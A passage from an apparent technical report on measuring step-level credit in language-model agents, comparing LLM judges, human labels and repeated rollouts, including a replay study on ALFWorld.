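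Reviewers labelled the same steps without seeing the annotators' answers, which gives a human standard to compare the judges against. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the same answer.

| Label | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
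| Progressed | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished. It was much worse at judging whether a target was feasible, where always answering "feasible" would score about 46. People marked 15.3% of the targets as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. The same model marked 9.7% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning made this worse.

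Return depends most on whether the task is feasible. If a task needs a file that doesn't exist, the return is zero however sensibly the agent acts. The judge in the key-and-door example doesn't account for feasibility in state C, where it gives "open" a score of 0.6 although the agent has no key and succeeds only one time in ten.

The progress labels have a different problem, which is their definition. Wang and colleagues told annotators to look for an observable change of state. Checking earlier work generally doesn't count, unless it reveals something, such as an error, that changes what the agent does next. So if an agent checks a total before sending an invoice, the check counts as progress when the total is wrong and usually doesn't when it is right. But the agent had to decide to check before it knew whether the total was right, and Q averages over both cases. Under the judge prompt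 quoted earlier from *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, by contrast, any step that gathers information needed later counts as positive.

Some step-level tests find much closer agreement. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns on four aspects of the agent's process, and its scores correlated at 0.912 with the average of three people's scores. The model and the people used the same detailed rubric for each task, so the result shows that the model can apply a rubric, but not whether steps that raise the return score well on it. With less guidance, judges tend to be generous. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports substantial agreement with people for a judge of whole episodes. A judge of single steps did worse, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.51 to 0.61, mainly because it was more lenient.

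### Correct steps and useful steps

Human labels would still differ from return if annotators were more careful, because they record whether a step is correct rather than how much it contributes. People judge correctness from what the agent knew and intended, while a step's contribution depends on where it leads compared with where the agent's other options would have led.

Suppose the behaviour policy is playing the key-and-door task and an annotator reads the transcripts. In one episode the agent searches the room and then tries the door. The annotator marks both steps as correct because it seems prudent to look around before acting and natural to try a closed door. In another episode the agent says it will search the room but enters the wrong command and picks up the key by accident. The annotator marks that step as a mistake.

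| Step | Annotator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Search the room, in A | Correct | −0.18 |
| Try the door without the key, in C | Correct | 0 |
| Pick up the key by accident, in A | Mistake | +0.18 |

Only the accidental step helps. It raises the agent's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, as a deliberate pick-up would. Trying the door contributes nothing because waiting would have done equally well. A judge trained to agree with this annotator would learn to encourage searching, and its agreement score would improve as it learned this.

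Labels are more informative when the annotator knows how the task works. An annotator who knew that the search never finds a key would mark the search as a mistake. But that annotator would be estimating Q by hand, and would also need to know how well the agent acts later.

### Naming the decisive error

Some benchmarks come closer to return by labeling the step that caused an episode to fail. Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong final count appears at step 19. The annotated error is step 16, so a judge that chose step 19 would get no credit.

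Judges often get this wrong. In the original tests on Who&When, their accuracy was 25.5% on the algorithm-generated part and 8.8% on the hand-crafted part. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reached 46.0% and 29.1% by tracing how errors pass from step to step.

The definition describes an experiment, but annotators usually apply it by reading the episode instead of running the experiment. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the Who&When labels come from expert judgement, and no episodes were rerun. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that labels made this way cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. It cites a study that sorted failures into 14 types and found that one of them, poor verification, also occurred in many successful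 runs.

A failure may also have no decisive step. In the key-and-door task, the target policy fails with probability 0.324. The probability that it takes the key, tries the door and still fails by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. In half of its failures, then, the agent chose the best action both times, and an annotator who had to name an error would label a correct action as a mistake.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show how much this can distort a benchmark. They studied customer-service agents whose tasks have a known correct sequence of database changes, so they could test by replay whether any step had made the goal unreachable. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the label was then placed at the point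 where it gave up, near the end. On three sets of these failures, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method they tried. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the same rule's accuracy was near chance.

Mistral-Small-24B, one of Naagarajan and Streif's judges, agreed with the labels on one set in 41% of cases. Agreement rose to 85% when they gave it the convention for giving up. Most of the original disagreement was therefore about the meaning of "decisive", since the model hadn't become better at working out what went wrong.

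An agent run often contains several errors that could be blamed for its failure. Naagarajan and Streif also examined TRAIL, a set of 143 annotated agent runs, and found more than one marked error in 81.1% of them. Annotators can still agree with each other. In *TrajAudit* (2026), those who marked the earliest decisive error in coding runs had a kappa of 0.78. They then corrected the marked step in 30 runs and let the agent continue. *TrajAudit* treats the result as support for the view that the marked steps lie on a causal path to failure, but not as proof that they are the only cause.

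In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared models' agreement with a label to the actual effect of the repairs they proposed. Thirteen models read 62 failed runs of simulated office work, and for each run they named one step and proposed a replacement for it. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its own original action. The label was the step that the other models chose most often, so it was a consensus of models, not a human judgement. GPT-6 Astra ranked first by agreement with the consensus and eighth by the success of its repairs. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. The correlation might be higher with more data, since no difference in repair success between any two models was statistically reliable.

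A human label can count a useful repair as wrong because it was made at a different step. In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email at step 43 of 44 was missing or incomplete. Most of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then usually succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the control. Three models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order instead. Two picked the same order, and the agent then succeeded three times in five. The third picked a different order, and the agent succeeded once in five. The control at step 34 never succeeded, so all three repairs helped, although they would be wrong according to a label at step 43. Another model chose step 42, next to the consensus step, and changed the amount of a refund. The agent then failed all five times, while the control succeeded three times.

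### Where people are still needed

The best use of human labels is to supply the reward where no program can. A person decides once per episode whether the task succeeded, and the discounted return from each earlier step is calculated from that label. This takes much less time than labelling every step, but the labels and checks for *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, still took about 800 hours. People also sometimes disagree about whether a task succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone-agent episodes, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing disputed cases.

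People can also record harm that the task's reward leaves out, such as an unwanted purchase made before the intended one. Model judges have been poor at this. When the GPT-4o mini judge of Lù and colleagues reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. *VERSE* (2026) compared diagnoses with replays of coding runs and found that reading a run identifies the type of failure far more reliably than the step where the run went wrong.

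Occasional random mistakes in success labels do limited damage. Suppose a labeller gets 10% of outcomes wrong, whatever the agent did. In state B, the measured success rate of "open" falls from 0.8 to 0.74 and that of "wait" rises from 0.2 to 0.26. The gap shrinks by a fifth, but the order is still right, and more episodes would make it clearer. Mistakes that depend on the agent's behaviour are worse. If one action tends to be followed by a confident claim of success that the labeller believes, that action will look better than it is, however many episodes there are.

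## Repeated rollouts as the reference value

Once a program or a person can tell whether an episode succeeded, nobody has to label its individual steps. The definition of value already describes an experiment: go back to a state, let the policy continue from there many times, and average the returns. Each continuation is a rollout. If G⁽ᵏ⁾ is the return of the k-th of K rollouts, the estimate is

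V̂(s) = (G⁽¹⁾ + G⁽²⁾ + … + G⁽ᴷ⁾) / K

Every rollout used to estimate Q(s, a) starts with action a in state s. Both estimates are correct on average for any number of rollouts K, even K = 1, but a small K leaves a large random error.

### How many rollouts it takes

Suppose a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount. The average return is then the success rate, and its standard error (the typical distance from the truth) is

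√(p(1 − p) / K)

where p is the true probability of success. The error is largest at p = 0.5, where 16 rollouts leave a standard error of 0.125. A comparison of two actions has two such errors, which combine as

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K)

When both actions have a success probability near 0.5, 16 rollouts for each action give a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference between their success rates, so a measured gap of 0.2 could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 rollouts for each action.

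In state B of the key-and-door task, 16 rollouts per action are easily enough to tell "open" from "wait", because their values differ by 0.6 and the standard error is 0.14. The advantage of taking the key under the target policy is much harder to measure because it is only 0.0576. If we estimate Q(A, key) and V(A) separately with 16 rollouts each, their difference has a standard error of 0.14. Reducing that error to half the advantage would take about 400 rollouts for each estimate.

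There is a cheaper way when we know the policy's probabilities and can list its actions. The target policy takes the key with probability 0.9, so

Adv(A, key) = Q(A, key) − 0.9 Q(A, key) − 0.1 Q(A, search) = 0.1 [Q(A, key) − Q(A, search)]

Sixteen rollouts per action give a standard error of only 0.012, but nobody can list every reply a language model might write at a given turn.

A small sample can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In state C, where the chance of success is 0.1, there is a 19% chance that all 16 rollouts fail. Putting the measured rate of 0 into the formula then gives a standard error of 0, as if success were known to be impossible. A Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0 to about 0.19.

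### Averages and "at least one success"

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways researchers turn rollouts into labels for training process reward models. A soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Only the soft label estimates value. The probability that a hard label is 1 is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which approaches 1 as K grows unless success is impossible. In state C, this probability is 57% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 16, and after the agent takes the key it is almost 100%. Hard labels would therefore usually rate searching the room as highly as taking the key, and would do so more often with more rollouts.

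A hard label shows whether the policy can still succeed, which seems closer to whether the solution so far is correct, but it is still an unreliable measure of correctness. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven generating models with human labels on mathematical solutions, and they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. One reason is that a model can make a mistake, notice it and still reach the right answer.

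Xie and colleagues treat such cases as noise and use a language model to discount successes that depended on correcting the step. For one 7-billion-parameter generator, this raised F1 against the human labels from 0.52 to 0.69. This discount would be wrong for a test against return, because a mistake that the policy reliably repairs lowers its return only a little, and the value should reflect that.

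### The noise ceiling on correlation

Errors in the reference also make a good judge look worse. Let X be the judge's score for a step, T the step's true value, and Y = T + E the measured value, where E is the error from using a finite number of rollouts. E averages zero whatever the true value is. If it is also unrelated to the judge's score, the covariance of X with Y is the same as with T. But Y varies more than T, so the correlation shrinks:

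corr(X, Y) = corr(X, T) × √(Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)))

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the reference. A perfect score has a correlation of 1 with T, so its correlation with Y is at most the square root of the reliability.

For a large set of steps where the six actions of the running example are equally common, the variance of true Q is 0.086, and the error variance of a single rollout averages 0.121. The judge's true correlation with Q is 0.93.

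| Rollouts per step | Reliability | Correlation shown by a perfect score | Correlation shown by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.60 would thus be a poor result against 16 rollouts per step and a very good one against a single rollout.

We can estimate the reliability by measuring every step twice with separate rollouts. The two errors are independent, so the correlation between the two sets of measurements equals the reliability of one set. We can also use a single set and split each step's rollouts in half. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r / (1 + r).

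Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be without noise. This correction fails if the judge has read the rollouts that supply the reference, because a lucky success makes the measured value too high and may also raise the judge's score.

For rank correlation, the formula is only a rough guide. Noise often swaps two steps whose values are close and rarely swaps two that are far apart, so its effect depends on how the values are spaced. The errors in rank also depend on the true rank, since the best step can only move down and the worst can only move up. Small samples also produce many ties. A safer method is to choose plausible true values, simulate K success-or-failure outcomes for each, and compute the rank correlation between the true values and the simulated measurements.

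### Value networks against measured values

Researchers have mostly used rollouts to test value networks, or critics, which learn during training to predict the return from each point in an episode. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training method, computes advantages from a critic's predictions. Critics for language models are usually language models that output a number, but unlike a prompted judge, they learn from actual returns.

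In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's critic on a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They measured the value of each reasoning step with 256 rollouts, giving a standard error of at most 0.031, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value. The critic's accuracy rose to 65% over training, while averages of a few fresh rollouts (nine by default) were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

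The 70% to 90% figure is weak evidence of accuracy in states where the outcome was still uncertain. An average of nine successes and failures can't be within 0.05 of 0.5, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the correct estimates must have come from states where success or failure was already nearly certain.

In a second test, more relevant to credit, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the step with the highest measured value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did barely better. Some of the five steps were probably too close in value for even 256 rollouts to separate, but near-ties can't fully explain the critic's low accuracy, because estimates from fresh rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy.

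The same critic looked good on a standard measure, with its predictions explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in the measured values. This is probably because values differ far more between easy and hard problems than between two ways of continuing one solution. A critic that predicts only a problem's difficulty can explain most of the variance and still be useless for choosing a step.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, reached a similar result with their State Value Estimation Benchmark. They stopped solutions at random points, ran 20 rollouts from each point, and measured how far various estimates were from the rollouts' average outcome. The simplest estimate ignores the partial solution and uses the average outcome of 40 complete attempts at the problem, much as GRPO does. On unseen problems involving many numbers, a critic based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model had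 a mean error of 0.161, against 0.164 for this simple estimate, and the two gave nearly identical predictions.

A larger comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter model, gave these mean errors:

| Estimate | Number problems | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 complete attempts | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic, tested on its training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
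| One rollout from the state | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two rollouts from the state | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |

Estimates from two rollouts were more accurate than the critic's in every field, although the critic had already trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues propose a method called Hista that needs no new rollouts. It averages the outcomes of existing attempts at the problem, giving more weight to those whose internal representations in the model are similar to that of the current state.

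Even a perfect estimate would have a nonzero error in this table, because the 20-rollout reference is noisy. A single rollout misses the true value p by 2p(1 − p) on average, so its error of 0.223 on number problems implies that p(1 − p) averages about 0.11. The typical error of the reference is then at most √(0.11/20), or about 0.07.

These results suggest using the task's average success rate as a simple control when testing a judge. A judge's scores may correlate well with value across many tasks only because they reflect how hard each task is. Comparing steps within one task removes that advantage, and comparing alternative actions in one state is better still.

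Extra information may help a critic with the harder comparison. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gave critics information hidden from the policy, such as the completed grid of a Sudoku puzzle. These critics explained more of the variance in returns than ordinary ones in all four experiments, with the largest gain on Sudoku. The experiments compared predictions with single returns, so even a perfect critic would explain only a share of the variance equal to the reliability of one rollout, which would be 41% in the running example.

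### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how values change within a response. They took 64 responses that a 4-billion-parameter model gave to mathematics problems and measured the value at 19 intermediate points in each, using 128 to 256 rollouts per point. The measured values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions hardly moved or moved the other way, which they call value flattening. It also occurred in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. As the grid grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

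Li and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the critic learns from one outcome R per response and has R as its target at every token. If v₁ to v_T are the predictions and v̄ is their average, the squared error separates into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so it penalizes any change in the critic's predictions. For example, if the true value is 0.2 in the first half of a response and 0.8 in the second, and the response succeeds, correct predictions have an average squared error of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, while a constant prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25.

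This penalty can't be the full explanation. With enough data, the true values still minimise the total error, because most responses that pass through the first state go on to fail. The second proposed cause helps explain why the critic doesn't learn these values. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, and Li and colleagues found that they produce very similar updates to the critic. Training on every token therefore repeats almost the same update many times, which makes the predictions for neighbouring states more alike.

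The proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each response (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth near the end of long responses. This reduced the critic's squared error at the three points by 36%, 11% and 21%, respectively. The policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks also rose from 37.6% to 45.6%.

The position of the points mattered. With three random points, accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Three random points limit the variance penalty just as much as three evenly spaced ones, so limiting the penalty doesn't explain the gain on its own. The result fits the second cause better, although good coverage of the response may also matter for other reasons.

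### Advantages from a language model's hindsight

In most of these tests the estimate comes from a trained critic. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method, RICL, that gets advantages from a language model without training one. After an episode, a second language model reads what followed each step and writes advice for that step. The policy then sees the same state again with the advice in its prompt. If the advice makes an action more likely, RICL gives that action a positive advantage, based on

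β log(π′(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

where π₀ and π′ are the policies without and with the advice, and β sets the scale. A correction that is the same for every action in the state completes the estimate, and RICL averages the results over several episodes.

The test used a row of cells with a key at the left end and a door at the right end, small enough that the experimenters could compute every advantage exactly. They also estimated advantages by averaging the returns of sampled episodes. RICL needed about 10 episodes to reach the accuracy that averaging reached with about 1,000.

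This is direct evidence that a language model's hindsight can track true advantage, but it comes from a very easy setting. Any language model's prior knowledge covers fetching a key before opening a door. That knowledge saves many episodes here but could mislead the model in an unusual task. The episode count also excludes the compute needed to write advice for every step.

Another limitation is that the measured error depends on the choice of β. The experimenters turned each set of advantages into an improved policy, with probabilities proportional to π₀ exp(advantage/β), and measured how far that policy was from the one given by the exact advantages. β cancels out of RICL's policy but not out of the exact one, so a small error doesn't show that RICL would find the right size of advantage without that choice of β.

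A theorem also supports RICL, but less strongly than the experiment does. It shows that for any two policies, there is some reward under which their log ratio is proportional to an advantage. The theorem would hold even for bad advice, because that reward can differ from the task's own. RICL also has to list every possible action to compute its correction, which was easy in this environment but isn't when an agent writes free text.

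### Scores that come with their own reliability

A process reward model usually learns from a small number of rollouts per step. If 12 of 16 succeed, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, but the usual training target is exactly 0.75. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to predict both a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is confident. Together these define a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over probabilities from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

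σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For μ = 0.74, σ is 0.22 if κ = 3 and 0.05 if κ = 63. The training objective rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the observed count, here 12 out of 16. A confident but wrong prediction therefore scores worse than an uncertain one. An additional penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate.

BetaPRM was better than a standard process reward model at choosing among 16 candidate solutions to visual mathematics problems, with an average gain of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the base model. The two models were about equally good at finding incorrect steps. In another experiment, using σ to decide when to stop generating candidates cut the number of tokens by up to a third and slightly raised accuracy.

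These gains show that the reliability estimate is useful, but not that σ is the right size. To test that, we could take many steps where σ is 0.05, run several hundred fresh rollouts from each, and check whether the success rates typically differ from μ by about 0.05. We could test a judge that reports its confidence in words or numbers the same way.

### What rollouts require

All of these measurements require returning to an earlier state. This is easy for a written solution, because the state is just the text so far, which anyone can feed back to the model. But an agent that has sent an email or placed an order has changed something outside its own text, so restoring the transcript doesn't restore the state.

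Chance also affects agents more than models solving mathematics problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate a step's advantage by subtracting the value before the step from the value after it, which works because the next token determines the next state. In state B of the running example, the agent's attempt to open the door either succeeds or fails at once. Under the target policy, the subtraction would give 0.26 after a success or −0.74 after a failure, while the true advantage of opening is 0.06. Each rollout therefore has to start before the action and take that same action, so that the average covers the environment's possible responses.

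The reference value also holds for only one policy, so it can mislead when researchers save money by letting a smaller model finish the episodes, or when training changes the policy after they measure the values.

Computing time is often the tightest limit on repeated rollouts. Li, Yan and colleagues needed more than 155,000 rollouts to check 64 responses. With nine rollouts per state, Kazemnejad and colleagues' method increased the time for one training update from 80 to 380 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and from 312 to 583 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The problem is worse for agents because each rollout may involve dozens of calls to a website or a terminal. Comparing two actions at every step of a 50-step episode, with 200 rollouts for each action, takes 20,000 rollouts. If each rollout averages 25 steps, checking one episode takes half a million steps.

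Logged episodes can sometimes replace new rollouts. The number of rollouts needed also depends on the question. A few rollouts at each of many steps may be enough to estimate a judge's overall correlation with value, because we can measure the noise and correct for it. Deciding whether the judge was right about one particular step can still take hundreds.

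## Replay tests of step credit in language model agents

Haiyue Zhang has run the closest existing test of whether step scores match what the steps lead to. Zhang's paper first appeared in August 2026, and later revisions softened several of its conclusions. The test uses tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands such as "take cloth 1 from toilet 1" and succeeds or fails within 50 steps. Because the household is simulated, an experimenter can restore it exactly as it was before any step. In a check of 20,538 rollouts, the restored episodes never diverged from the originals.

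### Rerunning one step

The replay of a single step has four stages:

1. Restore the episode to the moment before the step.
2. Take either the action that the agent originally took or one of four alternatives that the same policy proposed there.
3. Let the policy, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, continue to the end, and record success or failure.
4. Repeat this 16 times for each of the five actions, then subtract the average success rate of the four alternatives from that of the original action.

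The result is the step's replay contrast. The original action also needs new rollouts, because its recorded outcome was only one sample. In a failed episode, using that outcome would make every original action look worthless.

In the key-and-door task, replaying "take the key" under the target policy would give a success rate of about 0.74, compared with 0.1 for searching, so the contrast is 0.64. If the agent searches and then waits, the contrast is −0.64 for the search and 0 for the wait. These contrasts are differences in the probability of success, so they match differences in return only when γ = 1.

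The main experiment covers 43 episodes, with four steps from each, spread from early to late. Zhang carried out the whole procedure twice:

43 episodes × 4 steps × 5 actions × 16 rollouts × 2 = 27,520 rollouts

The two sets of rollouts, Bank A and Bank B, use the same steps, actions and policy, and differ only in their random seeds. Any difference between their results is therefore sampling noise.

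### How well the reference agrees with itself

Bank B always has 16 rollouts per action in this comparison, while Bank A has between 1 and 16:

| Rollouts per action in Bank A | Pearson correlation with Bank B | Spearman correlation with Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

Pearson correlation compares the values of the contrasts, and Spearman correlation compares their ranks across all 172 steps. More rollouts greatly improved the Pearson correlation but barely improved the Spearman correlation.

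We would expect this pattern if a few steps matter a lot and most hardly matter. Suppose one step in ten has a true contrast of 0.6, the rest have a contrast of 0, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we measure every step twice, the important steps will score well above the rest both times, so the Pearson correlation will be about 0.76. But the order of the other nine-tenths of the steps will be unrelated between the two measurements, so the Spearman correlation will be only about 0.27.

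Given the agreement between the banks, a perfect score would have a correlation of about √0.736 ≈ 0.86 with a single bank. Averaging the banks would raise this noise ceiling to 0.92. For rank correlation with a single bank, the same formula gives a ceiling of roughly √0.330 ≈ 0.57, so a judge with a pooled rank correlation of 0.5 would be close to the best possible result. The rank ceiling is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the Spearman correlation between the banks runs from 0.13 to 0.52, which puts the ceiling between 0.37 and 0.72.

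The banks agreed more on the order of steps within an episode. The median Spearman correlation was 0.60, although Zhang could compute it for only 29 of the 43 episodes. In the other 14, at least one bank gave all four steps the same contrast. Of the 258 pairs of steps from the same episode, 108 were tied in at least one bank, and the banks agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining 150.

Individual steps were much harder to measure. Only 3 of the 172 contrasts were clearly different from zero, and the typical interval was 0.59 wide.

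### A judge and a hindsight score

Zhang tested two kinds of score against an earlier, broader set of replays, which covered almost every step of 50 episodes but used only three rollouts per action.

The first score comes from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which labels each step −1, 0 or 1. Its prompt is adapted from TARL (Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning), a 2025 method for training agents that use tools. TARL also gives its judge the correct tool calls for the task, but ALFWorld has no such answer key, so the adapted judge works without one.

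The second is the hindsight score of HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), the method of Tan and colleagues described at the start of the report. The policy reads the episode's outcome and computes how probable the recorded command now is. The score is

q = exp(average log-probability of the command's tokens / 5)

divided by the average q in the episode, with the result limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

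For each episode, Zhang computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the replay contrasts, then took the median over episodes:

| Score | Median correlation | 95% interval | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 32 |
| Hindsight | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 37 |

A permutation test shuffled the scores among the steps of each episode 10,000 times. The judge's alignment was significantly higher than expected by chance (p = 0.0024 after correcting for two tests), but the hindsight score's alignment was not (p = 0.31).

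The judge's result looks somewhat less weak given the noise ceiling. Based on the agreement between the banks, we estimate the reliability of three rollouts per action at about 0.436² / 0.736 ≈ 0.26. Even a perfect score would then reach a correlation of only about 0.5, and correcting 0.114 for noise would roughly double it. This is only an approximation, because it uses a pooled Pearson correlation to correct a median of within-episode rank correlations.

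Zhang tried a more careful correction, which gave a correlation of 0.33 for the judge, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.53, and −0.03 for the hindsight score. But in simulations designed around a corrected correlation of 0.30, the supposed 97.5% upper limit fell below 0.30 in 18.7% of runs, so the revised paper withdraws the correction. There is no reliable estimate of how well either score would correlate with a noiseless reference.

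The judge's advantage also disappeared when Zhang subtracted the correlation of one shuffled copy of the judge's scores in each episode. The median difference was 0.026, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266. This doesn't contradict the permutation test, because a single shuffle adds noise of its own, whereas the permutation test averages over thousands. On simulated data with a true association of about 0.4, the permutation test detected the association around 90% of the time and the single-shuffle comparison around 60%.

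A more serious objection is that the judge's scores might reflect something other than the effect of each step. For example, the judge might give high scores to a type of command that happens to be useful in ALFWorld. Shuffling within episodes doesn't rule this out. The labels also depend on which model is the judge. On 11 episodes, GPT-4.1 gave the same label as the 72B judge for 74% of steps, with a kappa of only 0.50. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current judge could do.

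With 16 rollouts per action, the judge's median correlation rises to 0.775, but that figure covers only 13 of the 43 episodes and has an interval from 0 to 0.775. The number repeats because, with four steps, 0.775 is the highest correlation possible when the judge gives three of them the same score and the reference gives all four different values. A judge with three labels often can't do any better, and if it gives all four steps the same label, the correlation is undefined.

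### Fluency in the hindsight score

An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim about the hindsight score, that "credit here is largely an echo of fluency". Fluency is the probability the policy assigns to the action before it is given the outcome.

The score's formula makes some connection unavoidable. If ℓ is the action's average log-probability without the outcome, and g is the change when the policy sees the outcome, then

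log q = (ℓ + g) / 5

Suppose an episode has two actions, with ℓ = −0.1 and ℓ = −2, and conditioning on the outcome changes neither action's probability. The exact hindsight ratio would be 1 for both. HCAPO's working score instead divides by the episode average, which gives the more fluent first action 1.19 and the second 0.81.

In the ALFWorld episodes, the hindsight score had a median correlation of 0.88 with fluency, but fluency had almost no correlation with the replay contrast (−0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.09). Both findings held after revision. Zhang found a similar pattern with a second policy, Llama-3.1-8B, where the score's correlation with fluency was 0.93.

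The earlier version reported that fluency had more than twice the weight of a step's measured effect in explaining the score, with coefficients of 0.955 and 0.402. According to the revised appendix, the second coefficient is for g, the change caused by seeing the outcome, and the regression explains the gap between the score and the replay contrast, not the score alone. The regression therefore never compared fluency with a step's true effect, and the revised paper no longer treats the result as evidence of a mechanism.

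The revised version also keeps the correlation between the score and the replay contrast, which was −0.004 after adjusting for fluency. It now concludes only that no further association was detectable, whereas the earlier version concluded that none of the causal signal survived. With only three rollouts per action, noise could easily hide a modest signal.

One episode shows why the first interpretation seemed plausible. The agent issued the same command to take a cloth four times, although the simulation had returned "Nothing happens" after the first attempt. By the later attempts, its confidence in the command was above 0.9999 because a repeated command is easy to predict. A score based on probability will reward this kind of loop. The earlier version also called these steps pivotal because their replay contrasts were +0.333, −0.167 and +0.250. These contrasts may be noise, since a single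 success by the original action and none by the alternatives is enough to produce +0.333.

The assessment of the judge became more favourable in revision. Under the original rule, both scores failed because their intervals overlapped those of their shuffled controls. But two estimates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, so the rule could miss real differences. The permutation test added in revision detected the judge's modest alignment.

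### Choosing where to intervene

A score could be useful for repairing failed episodes even if it ranks steps poorly. Zhang tested this on 30 failures. In each one, Zhang took the step with the worst score out of four and picked the alternative at that step with the most successes in Bank A's rollouts. Zhang then used Bank B to measure how often that alternative succeeded.

The separate bank is necessary because the best-looking of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. If four alternatives each had a true success rate of 10%, the best-looking one would succeed, on average, in about 18% of the 16 rollouts used to choose it.

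For the hindsight score, the reported figures imply these success rates in Bank B:

| Step chosen by | Action taken there | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight score | The original action again | 1.7% |
| Hindsight score | The first alternative on the list | 2.7% |
| Hindsight score | The best alternative in Bank A | 10.2% |
| Random choice | The best alternative in Bank A | 6.9% |

The main result is the gain from 1.7% to 10.2%, or 8.54 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6. It shows that the whole procedure can find a better action than the original one. Both rows use the same step, so the gain doesn't show whether the score identified the right step.

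Comparing the last two rows shows the score's contribution, since they differ only in how the step was chosen. The difference is 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), so the score may have helped or had no effect. The judge's advantage over random steps was similar, at 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0).

Most of the gain came from the replays themselves. At the steps the hindsight score chose, taking the best alternative in Bank A instead of the first one listed added 7.5 points. A much simpler score, which picks the step where the policy was least confident, produced the same 8.54-point gain as the hindsight score. The two scores chose the same step in 23 of the 30 failures, which is unsurprising because the hindsight score closely follows fluency.

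The experiment was too small to settle whether the scores add anything. In Zhang's simulations, a study of 30 failures had only about a 45% chance of detecting a true 5-point advantage for the hindsight score over random steps. With 80 failures, the chance was about 91%.

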